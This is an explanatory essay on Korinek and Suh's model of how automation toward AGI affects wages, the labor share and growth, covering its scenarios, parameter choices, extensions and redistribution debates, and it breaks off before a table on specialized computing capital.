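# Korinek and Suh's scenarios for wages and the labor share in the transition to AGI

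## The model: why automation first raises wages and then lowers them

In March 2024 the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a theoretical paper about wages and output as machines take over more human work. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can, and ask whether wages would keep rising on the way to it or collapse. Their answer depends partly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, and on whether the economy builds up capital faster than it automates tasks. If enough complex tasks remain that only people can do, and investment keeps pace with automation, wages can rise forever. If every task is automated, wages collapse, and they can collapse well before that if automation outpaces investment.

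Capital means the goods people produce in order to make other things, such as factories, machines and, in this setting, computers and robots. Income from production goes either to workers or to the owners of capital, and the labor share is the fraction that workers receive. Wages can rise while the labor share falls, as long as output grows faster than wages.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) attributes today's high wages to the scarcity of labor. Output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the Industrial Revolution. Firms could multiply machines but not workers, so labor became the bottleneck and its pay rose along with output. He and Suh built their model to work out when that scarcity would end.

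### Tasks, complexity and the automation index

Korinek and Suh break work down into atomistic tasks, which are much smaller than anything in a job description and stay the same as jobs appear and disappear. For example, O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists teaching as one task of an economist. Korinek and Suh split it into many smaller tasks, including recalling theories, preparing slides, producing speech, decoding students' questions and reading their facial expressions.

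These tasks differ in complexity, meaning how hard they are to automate. Korinek and Suh prefer to measure complexity by the computation a machine needs to perform a task, counted in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. This ranking often differs from how hard people find the tasks. Adding two numbers takes a computer one FLOP, while a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but requires a great deal of computation from a robot.

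The automation index, I, is the highest complexity that machines can handle at a given date. It grows exponentially at a rate set outside the model. Korinek and Suh justify exponential growth by citing Moore's law (the doubling of chip performance about every two years) and the computing power used in leading AI systems, which had been doubling roughly every six months. The automated share, Φ, is the fraction of tasks whose complexity lies below the index.

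If the distribution of task complexity is bounded, Φ reaches 1 once the index passes the maximum, and machines can then do every task. If the distribution is unbounded, the unautomated share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

The case for a bound is that the brain is a finite physical object. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, describes it as a computing device that turns sensory inputs into actions, thoughts and emotional responses, and says biology limits how complex its work can get. He and Suh cite Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for an idea of where the limit lies. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent. At the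 time, a chip costing about $10,000 delivered 10^14. Carlsmith presented these numbers as rough calculations and warned that the right software might be very hard to create.

The case for an endless tail is mostly historical. Korinek notes that since the Industrial Revolution, people have automated simple tasks and moved on to more complex ones, and a plain extrapolation would have them continue. The tail can also be read as work that society may reserve for people even when machines could do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. This second reading is easier to defend. A finite brain cannot do work of unlimited complexity, so an endless tail of tasks that machines cannot do is at best an approximation to a very long one, but this limit does not apply to tasks that people refuse to hand over.

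### How tasks combine into output

Korinek and Suh combine the tasks with a standard formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A [ ∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, y(i) is the amount done of a task with complexity i, and A is a productivity parameter that stays constant in the basic model. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, which makes tasks complements, so the scarce tasks hold back output. For example, better slides do little for a lecturer who cannot answer questions.

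Within a single automated task, by contrast, one unit of capital can replace one unit of labor, so output is y = k + ℓ, where k is the capital used and ℓ the labor. Only labor can perform tasks above the index, so their output is y = ℓ.

Suppose now that workers do only the tasks that machines cannot do. All tasks enter the formula in the same way, so firms spread their K units of capital evenly over the automated tasks, which comes to K/Φ for each. They spread the L units of labor over the rest, at L/(1−Φ) each. If s stands for (σ−1)/σ, the integral then reduces to two terms, one for the automated tasks and one for the rest:

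Y = A [ Φ (K/Φ)^s + (1−Φ) (L/(1−Φ))^s ]^(1/s)

In a competitive market the wage w equals what one more unit of labor adds to output, which here is

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) (Y/L)^(1/σ) (1−Φ)^(1/σ)

### Two regions and the threshold between them

Firms keep workers out of automated tasks only while labor is the scarcer input, meaning K/Φ is larger than L/(1−Φ). In this labor-scarce region, an extra worker adds more to output than an extra machine, so it would be wasteful to give a worker a task that a machine can do. Korinek and Suh identify this region with the past 200 years.

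Automation wears the condition down from both sides. Capital spreads over more tasks and thins out, while workers crowd into fewer. The two amounts become equal when

Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

The labor-abundant region lies beyond this threshold. The remaining human-only tasks can no longer employ all workers at a wage above the return on capital, so some people work alongside machines on automated tasks, where a unit of labor produces exactly as much as a unit of capital. All workers in the basic model are alike and can switch tasks, so everyone's wage equals the return on capital. Output simplifies to Y = A(K + L), and a unit of labor and a unit of capital each earn A. In the model, "wage collapse" means the fall of the wage to this level.

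The threshold depends on capital per worker and not on the elasticity σ. With 9 units of capital for each unit of labor, the threshold is 90 percent of tasks, and with 99 units it is 99 percent. Strong complementarity does not protect workers, even though it means every remaining human task is badly needed, because the wage depends on what the last worker adds. In the labor-abundant region, the last worker is doing something a machine could do.

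Automation doesn't cause unemployment in this model, because wages adjust instead. Korinek accepts a common argument's premise that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, and can therefore always gain from trading with machines. But he disagrees that this is a reason not to worry about automation, because comparative advantage doesn't determine how good the terms of trade will be or how they will change. Horses still have a comparative advantage over humans in some work, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

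### A worked example with capital held fixed

Take A = 0.5, σ = 0.5, K = 4.6 and L = 1. With these values the output formula becomes

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L)

and the threshold is 4.6/5.6, or about 0.82. The figures below are computed from the paper's formulas; Korinek and Suh do not print them.

| Automated share Φ | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
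| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.40 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 91% |
| 0.58 | 2.00 | 1.42 | 0.13 | 71% |
| 0.70 | 2.54 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 0.80 | 2.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 22% |
| about 0.82 and above | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18% |

At first nearly all the gains go to workers, because capital is so plentiful relative to the tasks it can do that an extra unit is worth almost nothing. The wage peaks near Φ = 0.58 at almost three times its starting level. Between there and the threshold, output rises by another 40 percent, while the wage falls by about 65 percent to 0.50, its level before any automation. The wage stops falling when machines still cannot do 18 percent of tasks, and automating those tasks changes neither output nor wages as long as the capital stock stays the same.

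Korinek and Suh explain the rise and fall in wages by two opposing effects. Moving a task from scarce labor to plentiful capital raises output, and because tasks are complements, the work that people still do becomes more valuable. This is the productivity effect. The displacement effect lowers wages because workers whose tasks are automated crowd into the remaining human tasks, which reduces the value of an additional worker there.

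Automation's productivity gain shrinks relative to its displacement loss as more tasks are automated. In the example, at Φ = 0.40, automating one more percentage point of tasks raises the wage by about 5.2 percent through productivity and lowers it by about 3.3 percent through displacement. At 0.70, the gain is 3.0 percent and the loss is 6.7 percent. At 0.80, the gain is only 0.6 percent, because there is hardly more capital per automated task than labor per human task, and the loss is 10 percent. The loss grows because each percentage point is a larger share of the remaining human tasks, rising from a sixtieth at Φ = 0.40 to a twentieth at 0.80.

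With stronger complementarity, wages rise for longer and then fall more steeply. In Korinek and Suh's example with K = 10, L = 1 and σ = 0.2, the wage bill rises ever faster until about 80 percent of tasks are automated. It starts to fall when the automated share is around 83 percent, and has dropped by about 85 percent when the share reaches 10/11, or 91 percent, where the fall ends. Past wages would have given people in that economy no warning of the drop.

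Both examples leave out investment, which can change the outcome a great deal. For a given automated share below 1, more capital raises the wage, up to a ceiling of A(1−Φ)^(1/(σ−1)). With A = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the ceiling at Φ = 0.80 is 12.5, compared with the 0.62 that workers earn with 4.6 units of capital. At Φ = 1, the wage equals A however much capital there is. Korinek and Suh start their simulations from the same four values as the worked example, with an automated share of 0.608. That is already slightly past the share at which wages peak, so without new investment any further automation would lower wages.

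### Whether new tasks would rescue wages

The list of atomistic tasks never grows in this model, but other economists give new tasks a central role. In *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2018), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model automation that reduces the labor share and may reduce wages when capital is fixed. New versions of tasks, in which people have the advantage over machines, have the opposite effect. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they call this the reinstatement effect and argue that it always raises both the demand for labor and the labor share.

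Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, object that much research on automation treats the set of human tasks as "finite and static", which would leave workers an ever narrower range of activities as machines advance. They think this conflicts with what happened when employment shrank in farming, textiles and mining. To study that history, they linked eight decades of new job titles to US census records. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found that younger and more educated workers do a disproportionate share of new work. The MIT Stone Center's post of the same title reports that 18 percent of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970.

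Korinek and Suh grant that innovation creates new jobs, but they argue that a new job recombines old atomistic tasks. Their example is prompt engineering, which means writing instructions for an AI system. A prompt engineer defines a desired result, drafts a text, enters it, reads the answer, judges it and decides whether to try again. People did all of these things long before language models existed.

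The reply is strong for full automation. If machines can do every component, including keeping track of the plan, new combinations of them don't create work that machines can't do. The reply is weaker for the period before full automation, because the weights of atomistic tasks in the economy can change even if the list of tasks never does. If new jobs draw heavily on the components that machines still handle badly, the automated share Φ is lower than it would otherwise have been at the same automation index, and wages get much the same support as from Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement. Korinek and Suh exclude this possibility by assuming a fixed distribution of tasks.

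Census data cannot easily settle the question because they record job titles rather than atomistic tasks, which nobody has measured. The historical evidence does not clearly support the optimists either. Acemoglu and Restrepo broke down the slower employment growth of the three decades before their study and found that displacement had sped up and reinstatement had weakened.

### Whether one scale can order all tasks

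The model also ranks every task on a single scale, and the index moves along it from simple tasks to complex ones. This order doesn't affect the average wage, because the formulas include only Φ, the share of tasks that machines can do, and not which tasks those are. The hump and the threshold would still appear if tasks were automated in any other order.

The scale matters for predicting when tasks will be automated because it ties automation to the growth of computing power, but there are reasons to doubt that tie. Carlsmith calls computational power "multidimensional" because memory and the speed of moving data matter as well as arithmetic, and arithmetic is often not what limits an AI system. Training also takes far more computation than use. One image-recognition network he cites needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. Korinek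 and Suh measure a task by the computation needed to perform it, but the six-month doubling they cite is a trend in the computation used for training. A task that takes little computation to perform may still be automated late if training a machine to do it takes a lot.

Korinek gives examples of delayed automation that have little to do with computation. Restoring antique clocks depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, and the market is too small to attract much effort. The law requires judges to be natural persons. He also expects robots that can do any physical job to arrive later than AI that can do any cognitive one. But he and Suh argue that physical work is hard to automate in large part because it requires heavy computation, so it belongs on the same scale as cognitive work. In their extension on worker skills, they mention that separate groups of workers could have separate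 task distributions, but they rank workers along one dimension instead.

A defender of the model could drop computation and define a task's complexity as its rank by the date machines take it over. The wage results would all still hold. But the index would no longer have a measured growth rate, so the number of years until the threshold would have to come from another source, such as expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

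## The four simulated scenarios and their numbers

### Where the dates and probabilities come from

The dates in Korinek and Suh's simulations come from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In May 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). The same week, he predicted that this would take "five to 20 years but without much confidence" (The Next Web, 2023). His earlier estimate had been 30 to 50 years, and he added that he might be totally wrong.

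Korinek made the two ends of that range into scenarios in his IMF essay of December 2023. AGI arrives in 20 years in the baseline scenario and in 5 in the aggressive one. In a third, business as usual, AI automates some cognitive work and the displaced workers move into jobs that are more productive on average. Korinek said he was highly uncertain but gave each scenario more than a 10 percent chance, and he urged policymakers to prepare for all three. These minimums total only 30 percent, so they don't show which scenario he thought most likely. *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024), a lecture from October 2024, kept the same probabilities but shortened the aggressive scenario to "3-5 years". The March 2024 paper adds a fourth scenario, a bout of automation, and gives no probabilities for any of the four.

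Hinton was forecasting when AI would be more intelligent than people, but the simulations use his dates for the automation of every task in the economy, which is more demanding. Korinek himself thought the robots this requires would probably take longer than five years. In April 2025, Hinton gave a range of 4 to 19 years, with a good chance of 10 or less, according to PPC Land. That range runs from 2029 to 2044, only a year later than the 2028 to 2043 he had forecast two years earlier.

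### The parameters

All four simulations share these values:

| Parameter | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.04 | Discount rate: how much less households value consumption for each year they wait |
| η | 2 | Risk aversion; here, how strongly households dislike uneven consumption over time |
| δ | 0.1 | Share of the capital stock that wears out each year |
| σ | 0.5 | Elasticity of substitution between tasks |
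| A | 0.5 | Productivity, and also the wage after a collapse |
| L | 1 | Amount of labor |
| Φ₀ | 0.608 | Share of tasks already automated at the start |
| K₀ | 4.6 | Capital at the start |

Korinek and Suh call the first five values standard in the literature. They chose the last two so that workers would start with 66 percent of income. The output formula confirms this:

Y = 0.5 / (0.608²/4.6 + 0.392²) = 0.5 / (0.080 + 0.154) ≈ 2.14

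The labor share is the second term in the brackets divided by the sum of the terms, or 66 percent. The wage is 66 percent of 2.14, or about 1.40. A unit of capital earns about 0.16 a year, or 6 percent after depreciation.

They also describe 4.6 as the steady-state capital stock for the initial technology, which is only roughly true. Households stop adding capital when its return falls to ρ + δ, or 14 percent. By the paper's formulas, that happens at about 5.07 units, so the economy starts slightly below its steady state.

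The starting point is also just past the level of automation at which wages peak when capital is fixed, so automating one more percentage point of tasks without new investment would lower the wage by about 0.7 percent.

### The race between automation and saving

Households in the model choose how much to consume and how much to invest, knowing how automation will proceed. Their best plan makes consumption grow at the rate

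(R − ρ − δ) / η

where R is the return on a unit of capital. Automation raises R, because there are more tasks for capital to do, and the higher return makes saving more attractive. The extra capital then raises wages for as long as labor remains scarce.

Korinek and Suh derive the saving rate at which new capital exactly cancels the wage loss from automation. At the starting point, replacing worn-out capital takes about 22 percent of output. The additional saving needed to keep the wage from falling is less than 1 percent of output in the business-as-usual scenario, about 4 percent in baseline AGI and about 16 percent in aggressive AGI. This requirement grows as fewer tasks are left for humans. When 80 percent of tasks are automated in baseline AGI, around year 10, an economy that has built its capital up to 10 units needs to save an additional 18 percent of output.

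The paper's Proposition 5 limits how much saving can raise wages. The lower bound on the wage is what workers would earn if capital never grew. The upper bound is what they would earn if capital adjusted instantly to every advance in automation, bringing its return back to 14 percent. The table applies both bounds to baseline AGI, where the automated share rises in a straight line from 60.8 to 100 percent. The figures follow from the paper's formulas. For aggressive AGI, the same figures apply with the years divided by four.

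| Year | Automated share | Wage, capital frozen | Wage, capital adjusts instantly | Capital per worker above which labor stays scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 71% | 1.14 | 2.27 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 80% | 0.60 | 4.30 | 4.1 |
| 15 | 90% | 0.50 | 14.2 | 9.2 |
| 19 | 98% | 0.50 | 301 | 50 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | no amount is enough |

Until the last task is automated, workers could become richer than ever if capital builds up fast enough. At full automation the two bounds meet at A, so saving cannot prevent the collapse, only change its date. The collapse comes before full automation because the capital needed to keep labor scarce grows more than fivefold between years 15 and 19, and without limit in the final year (last column).

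### When some tasks always remain

With an unbounded task distribution, the outcome depends only on the product λg, the yearly percentage by which the unautomated share of tasks shrinks. Here g is the growth rate of the automation index, and λ measures how quickly the tail of complex tasks thins out. This is why Korinek and Suh can make lasting wage growth conditional on slow automation in one version of their abstract and on a thick tail in another.

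Proposition 7 compares λg with the economy's long-run growth rate when capital is the only limit, which is (A − ρ − δ)/η, or 18 percent a year with these parameters. This gives two thresholds, at 9 and 18 percent:

- If λg is at most 9 percent, automation limits growth. Wages and output both grow at λg/(1−σ), which here is twice λg.
- If λg is between 9 and 18 percent, capital limits growth. Output grows at 18 percent and wages grow more slowly, at (18 − λg)/σ percent. When λg is 12 percent, for example, wages grow at 12 percent.
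- If λg is above 18 percent, automation outruns capital for good and the wage falls to A, even though there are always tasks that only people can do.

The March 2024 text contains an error about the middle range. In the proposition, the labor share converges to one there, meaning that workers would receive all income, but in the appendix proof it converges to zero. Zero is correct, because if wages grow at 12 percent and output at 18 percent, workers' share of output must shrink toward zero. The appendix also includes a case in which the share tends to one, but rules it out as contradictory, and the mistake may come from confusing the numbering of the two lists. No corrected version seems to have followed, since in August 2026 the Darden School of Business' faculty page *Anton Korinek* still listed the paper with its original date. The error does not affect the simulations.

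### Business as usual

In this scenario λg is 1 percent, far below both thresholds. Output grows at about 2 percent a year and wages grow at nearly the same rate. Korinek and Suh compare this to the experience of advanced countries over the past century.

Korinek and Suh describe the accompanying fall in the labor share as small. That is true over a few decades, but the fall continues for a very long time. Their formula gives a long-run labor share of 57 percent, down from 66, assuming households save 56 percent of output forever. Households that follow the consumption rule would save less in an economy growing at 2 percent. At that growth rate, the rule requires an 18 percent return on capital, which under the production formula implies a saving rate and a labor share of 40 percent each. Workers would still receive about half of income after a century.

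### Baseline and aggressive AGI

Both AGI scenarios use a bounded distribution in which machines take over a constant number of percentage points of tasks each year, about 2 in the baseline and 8 in the aggressive case. As fewer tasks remain, this constant amount becomes a larger percentage of them. In the baseline, the unautomated share shrinks by 5 percent a year at the start, by 10 percent at the halfway point and by more than 18 percent once fewer than about five and a half years are left before full automation. In the aggressive scenario, it shrinks by 20 percent a year from the start. Proposition 7 strictly applies only to constant rates, but the comparison helps explain why workers in the aggressive scenario get so little time.

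In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before full automation. In the aggressive scenario, they collapse after about 3 years. In both, the wage falls to 0.50, about 64 percent below its starting level, and stays there, while output growth settles at 18 percent a year, enough to double output about every four years.

Freezing capital at 4.6 units gives a sense of how much saving contributes. The economy would then cross into the labor-abundant region after about 10.9 years in the baseline scenario and 2.7 years in the aggressive one, where investment hardly delays the collapse.

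The model has a single representative household that owns all the capital, so its total income keeps rising after its wage collapses. People who own little besides their ability to work would fare very differently, but the simulations don't follow them separately. Replacing scarce labor with plentiful machines causes both the boom in output and the fall in wages. Korinek argues in the IMF essay that it should therefore be possible to design institutions that compensate workers out of the gains.

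### A bout of automation

The fourth scenario mixes the two kinds of distribution. AI automates a large fraction of tasks within a few years, for example most cognitive work, but an endless tail of tasks remains, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse much as they do in the aggressive AGI scenario. The economy then accumulates capital quickly while automation becomes very slow, and around year 9 it has enough capital to make labor scarce again. Wages rise above A and keep growing.

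The slump lasts longer when the tail is smaller. Korinek and Suh weight the two parts of the mixture by ω and 1 − ω but leave the value of ω out of their parameter table. If 5 percent of tasks stay human, labor becomes scarce again once there are more than 19 units of capital per worker. If only 1 percent stay human, the threshold is 99 units, which takes about nine more years to reach at 18 percent growth. With 5 percent of tasks left to people and a return on capital of 18 percent, the formulas give an eventual wage of about 37, or 26 times its starting level.

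Policymakers could most easily misread events in this scenario. For several years, wages and growth would look the same as on the way to full automation. The difference would be a small set of remaining human tasks that did not yet visibly affect pay.

### What drives the numbers

The 18 percent growth rate depends heavily on A. After a wage collapse, a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and its return after depreciation is 40 percent, compared with 6 percent at the start. If A were 0.3 and the other parameters in the growth formula stayed the same, long-run growth would be 8 percent, and the thresholds for λg would fall to 4 and 8 percent. Later work, including *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), still uses these results as a reference point for fast growth.

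Growth also depends on how strongly households respond to the higher return. The long-run saving rate in the AGI scenarios is

(A − ρ − δ + ηδ) / (Aη) = 56 percent of output

The economy initially needs to save only about 22 percent of output to maintain its capital. If households kept saving at that rate after the collapse, output would eventually grow by less than 1 percent a year instead of 18. With λg at 1 percent, capital keeps ahead of automation in the long run only if the saving rate stays above (λg + δ)/A, which is 22 percent. Below that, even the business-as-usual scenario would eventually end in a wage collapse. The optimistic result for wages and the rapid output growth both assume that people will put off a great deal of consumption when the return on capital is high.

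The simulations also leave out most of what slows an economy down. Capital moves instantly from old tasks to newly automated ones, and displaced workers immediately find other work at whatever wage the market sets. In the IMF essay, Korinek lists organizational frictions, regulation and chip shortages among the things that could delay the rollout of AGI, and he calls the results an "illustration of possibilities". Such delays would postpone the collapse if they slowed automation, but would bring it forward if they slowed investment more than automation.

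Korinek and Suh assume the timing in every scenario rather than using trends in computing power to estimate when machines will reach the most complex human task. They set full automation at 5 or 20 years because Hinton named those numbers, and they set λg at 1 percent, which reproduces familiar growth. They also choose a straight-line path from the start to full automation by setting the shape parameter of the distribution to 1.

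The starting automated share of 60.8 percent is also inferred rather than measured. It is the value that produces a 66 percent labor share given the model's other parameters, and a different elasticity of substitution would imply a different value. The distance from today's economy to the threshold is therefore as uncertain as the speed at which automation approaches it.

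## How the authors' own variations change the outcome

The four simulations assume that capital can grow without limit, that automation is the only technological progress, that all workers are alike, and that all machines are alike. Korinek and Suh relax these assumptions one at a time and also ask what would happen if society reserved some work for people.

### A factor in fixed supply

People can build more factories and chips, but they cannot make more land, minerals or sunlight. Korinek and Suh separate such inputs from capital and represent them by a fixed amount M:

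Y = A X^α M^(1−α)

Here X is the combined amount of all tasks, and 1−α is the share of income going to owners of the fixed factor, which Korinek and Suh set at 10 percent. Chips are also scarce today, but they count as capital because firms can make more of them.

Adding a fixed factor, such as land or minerals, has little direct effect on wages. For a given capital stock, labor stops being scarce at the same share of automated tasks as before, and wages peak only slightly earlier. The larger harm to wages comes from reduced saving. In the basic model, after a wage collapse, capital earns a return of A regardless of how much there is, so households keep adding to it. With a fixed factor, the return falls as more machines share the same land and minerals, and households stop adding capital once the return falls to 14 percent. This limits the capital stock, but the amount needed to keep labor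 scarce grows without limit as fewer tasks are left to humans. According to Proposition 10, automation therefore eventually outpaces capital accumulation, even if automation is slow and some tasks always remain. This does not happen if people never hand over a fixed share of tasks, because the amount of capital needed then stops growing.

Wages also fall further than in the basic model. In the labor-abundant region the wage equals the return on capital, and the consumption rule ties that return to the growth rate g:

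w = R = ρ + δ + ηg = 0.14 + 2g

Growth of 18 percent again gives 0.50. With a fixed factor and no other technological progress, growth stops and the wage settles at 0.14.

In Korinek and Suh's simulation, which otherwise follows business as usual, wages peak after about 10 years and labor loses its scarcity after 25. These dates are much less certain than the direction, because Korinek and Suh don't give the value of M or restate the automation rate. If the rate is still 1 percent, machines can do only 69 percent of tasks after 25 years, and labor would lose its scarcity then only if capital had fallen to 2.3 units per worker, half the starting stock in the other simulations. If M is 1 and the other parameters stay the same, the ceiling by their formulas is about 118,000 units of capital per worker, and labor could stay scarce for centuries.

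The 10 percent share may also be too high. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a 2023 survey revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek estimate that the natural resource share is below 5 percent and not rising appreciably. They add that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. The formula holds the resource share constant, but the share could change. If machines are a poor substitute for resources, the resource owners' share will rise toward 100 percent as machines multiply.

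### Automated research

In the extension on research, productivity A rises through discoveries, which also consist of atomistic tasks. Γ is the automated share of research tasks, and Φ is still the automated share of production tasks. The parameter θ measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery: a positive value means that it helps, and a negative one that new ideas become harder to find. By Proposition 11, technology and output grow ever faster, and reach infinity in finite time, once

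Γ / ((1−Φ)(1−θ)) > 1

If machines do half of research (Γ = 0.5) and θ is zero, the condition requires Φ to be above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, capital grows in proportion to A². The pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of capital, and therefore to A, so A grows at a constant percentage rate. At Φ = 0.6, capital grows in proportion to A^2.5 and the pace of discovery to A^1.25, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. Higher output pays for more capital, which speeds up research, which raises output again. As Φ approaches 1, even a little automated research is enough to start this loop.

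A worker who does a machine's job still earns at least A, but A now rises without limit. The labor share still falls, because capital grows and the number of workers doesn't. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, output becomes infinite shortly after year 10.

They prove the result for σ = 1, which makes tasks easier to substitute for one another than in the main simulations. Φ then equals capital's share of income, so a 66 percent labor share implies a starting value of 34 percent instead of 60.8 percent. Setting θ at zero also makes the result easier to reach. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that corresponds to 1−θ of about 3, which means Φ would have to exceed 83 percent with half of research automated.

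The proof also assumes a constant saving rate, no depreciation and a fixed division of capital between research and production. Like most such models, it makes another doubtful assumption, that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible at very large scales, because researchers can only divide a problem so far, but still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a more general condition that allows for feedback between sectors.

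Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to limit research eventually, but they leave it to others to model both effects together. The two effects move wages in opposite directions. Trammell and Korinek's survey covers the effects on growth and gives a condition for when growth explodes. If machines do all production and the fixed factor receives 10 percent of income, growth still explodes when Γ is above 0.1(1−θ), which is 30 percent of research on Bloom's estimate.

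The wage formula above suggests that wages rise while growth accelerates. If technology instead improves by a steady 1 percent a year, output grows by 10 percent and the wage stays at 0.34. If growth ends, the wage returns to 0.14. These results also assume that new technology makes both workers and machines more productive. Trammell and Korinek find that wages fall toward zero if resources are fixed and technology improves only machines that can replace workers perfectly.

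### Jobs reserved for people

Korinek and Suh call the work that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs". If society reserves a large enough share of work, labor stays scarce and wages keep growing even when full automation is technically possible.

Korinek and Suh give two reasons why such jobs may not stay reserved for humans. If AI judges prove much fairer than human ones, leaving verdicts to people may become hard to defend. And a robot priest might do the job so well, perhaps even making deliberate mistakes, that nobody can tell it from a person.

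Korinek thinks some demand for people could last longer because being human is part of the service. Parents may want a human carer for their children, and soccer fans may not be impressed by a team of robots. He also thinks people may have to remain the final judges of whether AI systems act on human values. But he expects many professionals to become a "human veneer", passing on an AI system's advice. He expects even the more durable jobs to shrink, because choosing a human provider will mean giving up more quality as machines improve.

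### The automation rate that maximizes wage growth

Under the paper's parameters, a government that cared only about long-run wage growth would automate 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year (Proposition 12). Wages would then grow at 18 percent, nine times the business-as-usual rate, so the government would want to speed up automation in that scenario. It would want to slow automation only when machines would otherwise take over tasks faster than capital can build up.

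In the baseline AGI scenario, the planner starts to hold automation back around year 14. The natural pace of automation passes 9 percent a year around year 9, but because it was slower before then, machines can't do as many tasks as they would have on a steady 9 percent path until year 14 or 15. About a tenth of tasks are then left for people. The rule is about long-run growth, so a planner who also cared about earlier wages would probably slow automation sooner.

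The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but the lost output eventually approaches 100 percent of what the economy could have produced. The formulas give both economies a long-run growth rate of 18 percent, but the economy that holds automation back approaches that rate slowly from below, so the gap keeps compounding. The policy doesn't preserve labor's share of income either. At exactly 9 percent, the paper's formula gives a long-run labor share of zero, though the decline is slow.

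### Slowing automation or redistributing income

The size of the forgone output is a strong argument for redistribution. If holding automation back reduces output by 90 percent, the fully automated economy could give workers a tenth of its output, and they would receive as much as the slower economy's entire output. Korinek proposes giving workers "a small sliver" of the output from AGI.

Transfers are hardest to finance soon after wages collapse. Restoring the starting wage of 1.40 after a fall to 0.50 takes 0.90 per worker. That is 18 percent of output when the economy has 9 units of capital per worker, and less than 2 percent when it has 100, about 13 years later at 18 percent annual growth. Slowing automation also sacrifices little output in that early period, so a temporary slowdown while governments set up transfers is easier to justify than a permanent one.

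The choice of tax also matters, because wages depend on capital accumulation while labor is scarce. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes as labor income declines. A constant consumption tax falls on wages and existing wealth without discouraging saving. Taxes on robots or computing power would distort investment at this stage, so Korinek and Lockwood would reserve them for a later stage, when AI systems absorb much of what the economy produces. They also favor taxing income from fixed factors such as land, a tax that would raise up to 10 percent of output in the fixed-factor extension. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also gives consumption taxes a primary role, partly because they generally harm investment less than capital taxes.

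*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds a similar tradeoff in a model where households differ in skill and wealth. In one scenario, automation raises total consumption but lowers consumption among low-skilled households with few assets. A tax that eliminates automation protects the pay of exposed workers but reduces productivity growth and capital accumulation.

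Redistribution is less attractive if firms automate too much. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), they do, and neither unconditional transfers nor a proportional profit tax corrects this. The tax fails because the level of automation that maximizes profit also maximizes any fixed fraction of it. Korinek and Suh's basic model has no such market failure, so in that model it is an advantage that transfers don't change how much firms automate.

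The other weakness of redistribution is political. People who rely on transfers need the continued consent of whoever controls the government, and they lack the bargaining power that scarce workers have over wages. Korinek acknowledges the political obstacles and thinks they are worse between countries, since no established institution redistributes income globally on a large scale.

### Workers of differing skill

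Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can perform. When the automation index passes a worker's limit, machines can do every task that worker can, so the worker earns the same as a unit of capital. Workers whose limits are still above the index share the human-only tasks and compete only with one another.

In the earlier example, with 4.6 units of capital and 80 percent of tasks automated, everyone earned 0.62. If machines have overtaken half of the workers, the formulas give those workers a wage of 0.29 and the other half 1.89. Average pay rises to 1.09 because fewer people crowd into the human-only tasks. Korinek and Suh write the lower wage as A, or 0.50 here, but the return on capital is below A while skilled labor is scarce.

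If human skill has a maximum, machines eventually overtake every worker. If it doesn't, a shrinking group of workers earns ever more while nearly everyone else's wages fall to the return on capital. People who have invested heavily in their skills lose the most when machines overtake them.

This ranking assumes that machines overtake the least skilled workers first. Trammell and Korinek report mixed evidence so far. AI has narrowed productivity gaps between workers in coding, customer service and writing, but widened them in debate and among entrepreneurs in developing countries. A single measure of skill is therefore a poor predictor of who loses first.

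### Computing power as specific capital

In the basic model, firms can move capital freely between tasks. Korinek and Suh's last extension ties each unit of capital to one task, because a truck factory, for example, can't run a language model. Their main example of such specialized capital is computing power. The restriction changes little when automation is slow and steady, because firms can build the right equipment as they go, but it matters when a burst of progress makes many tasks automatable before the computing power for them exists.

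Suppose the automated share suddenly rises from 60.8 to 70.8 percent in the simulated economy, with other capital fixed at 4.6 units. The paper's formulas give these values:

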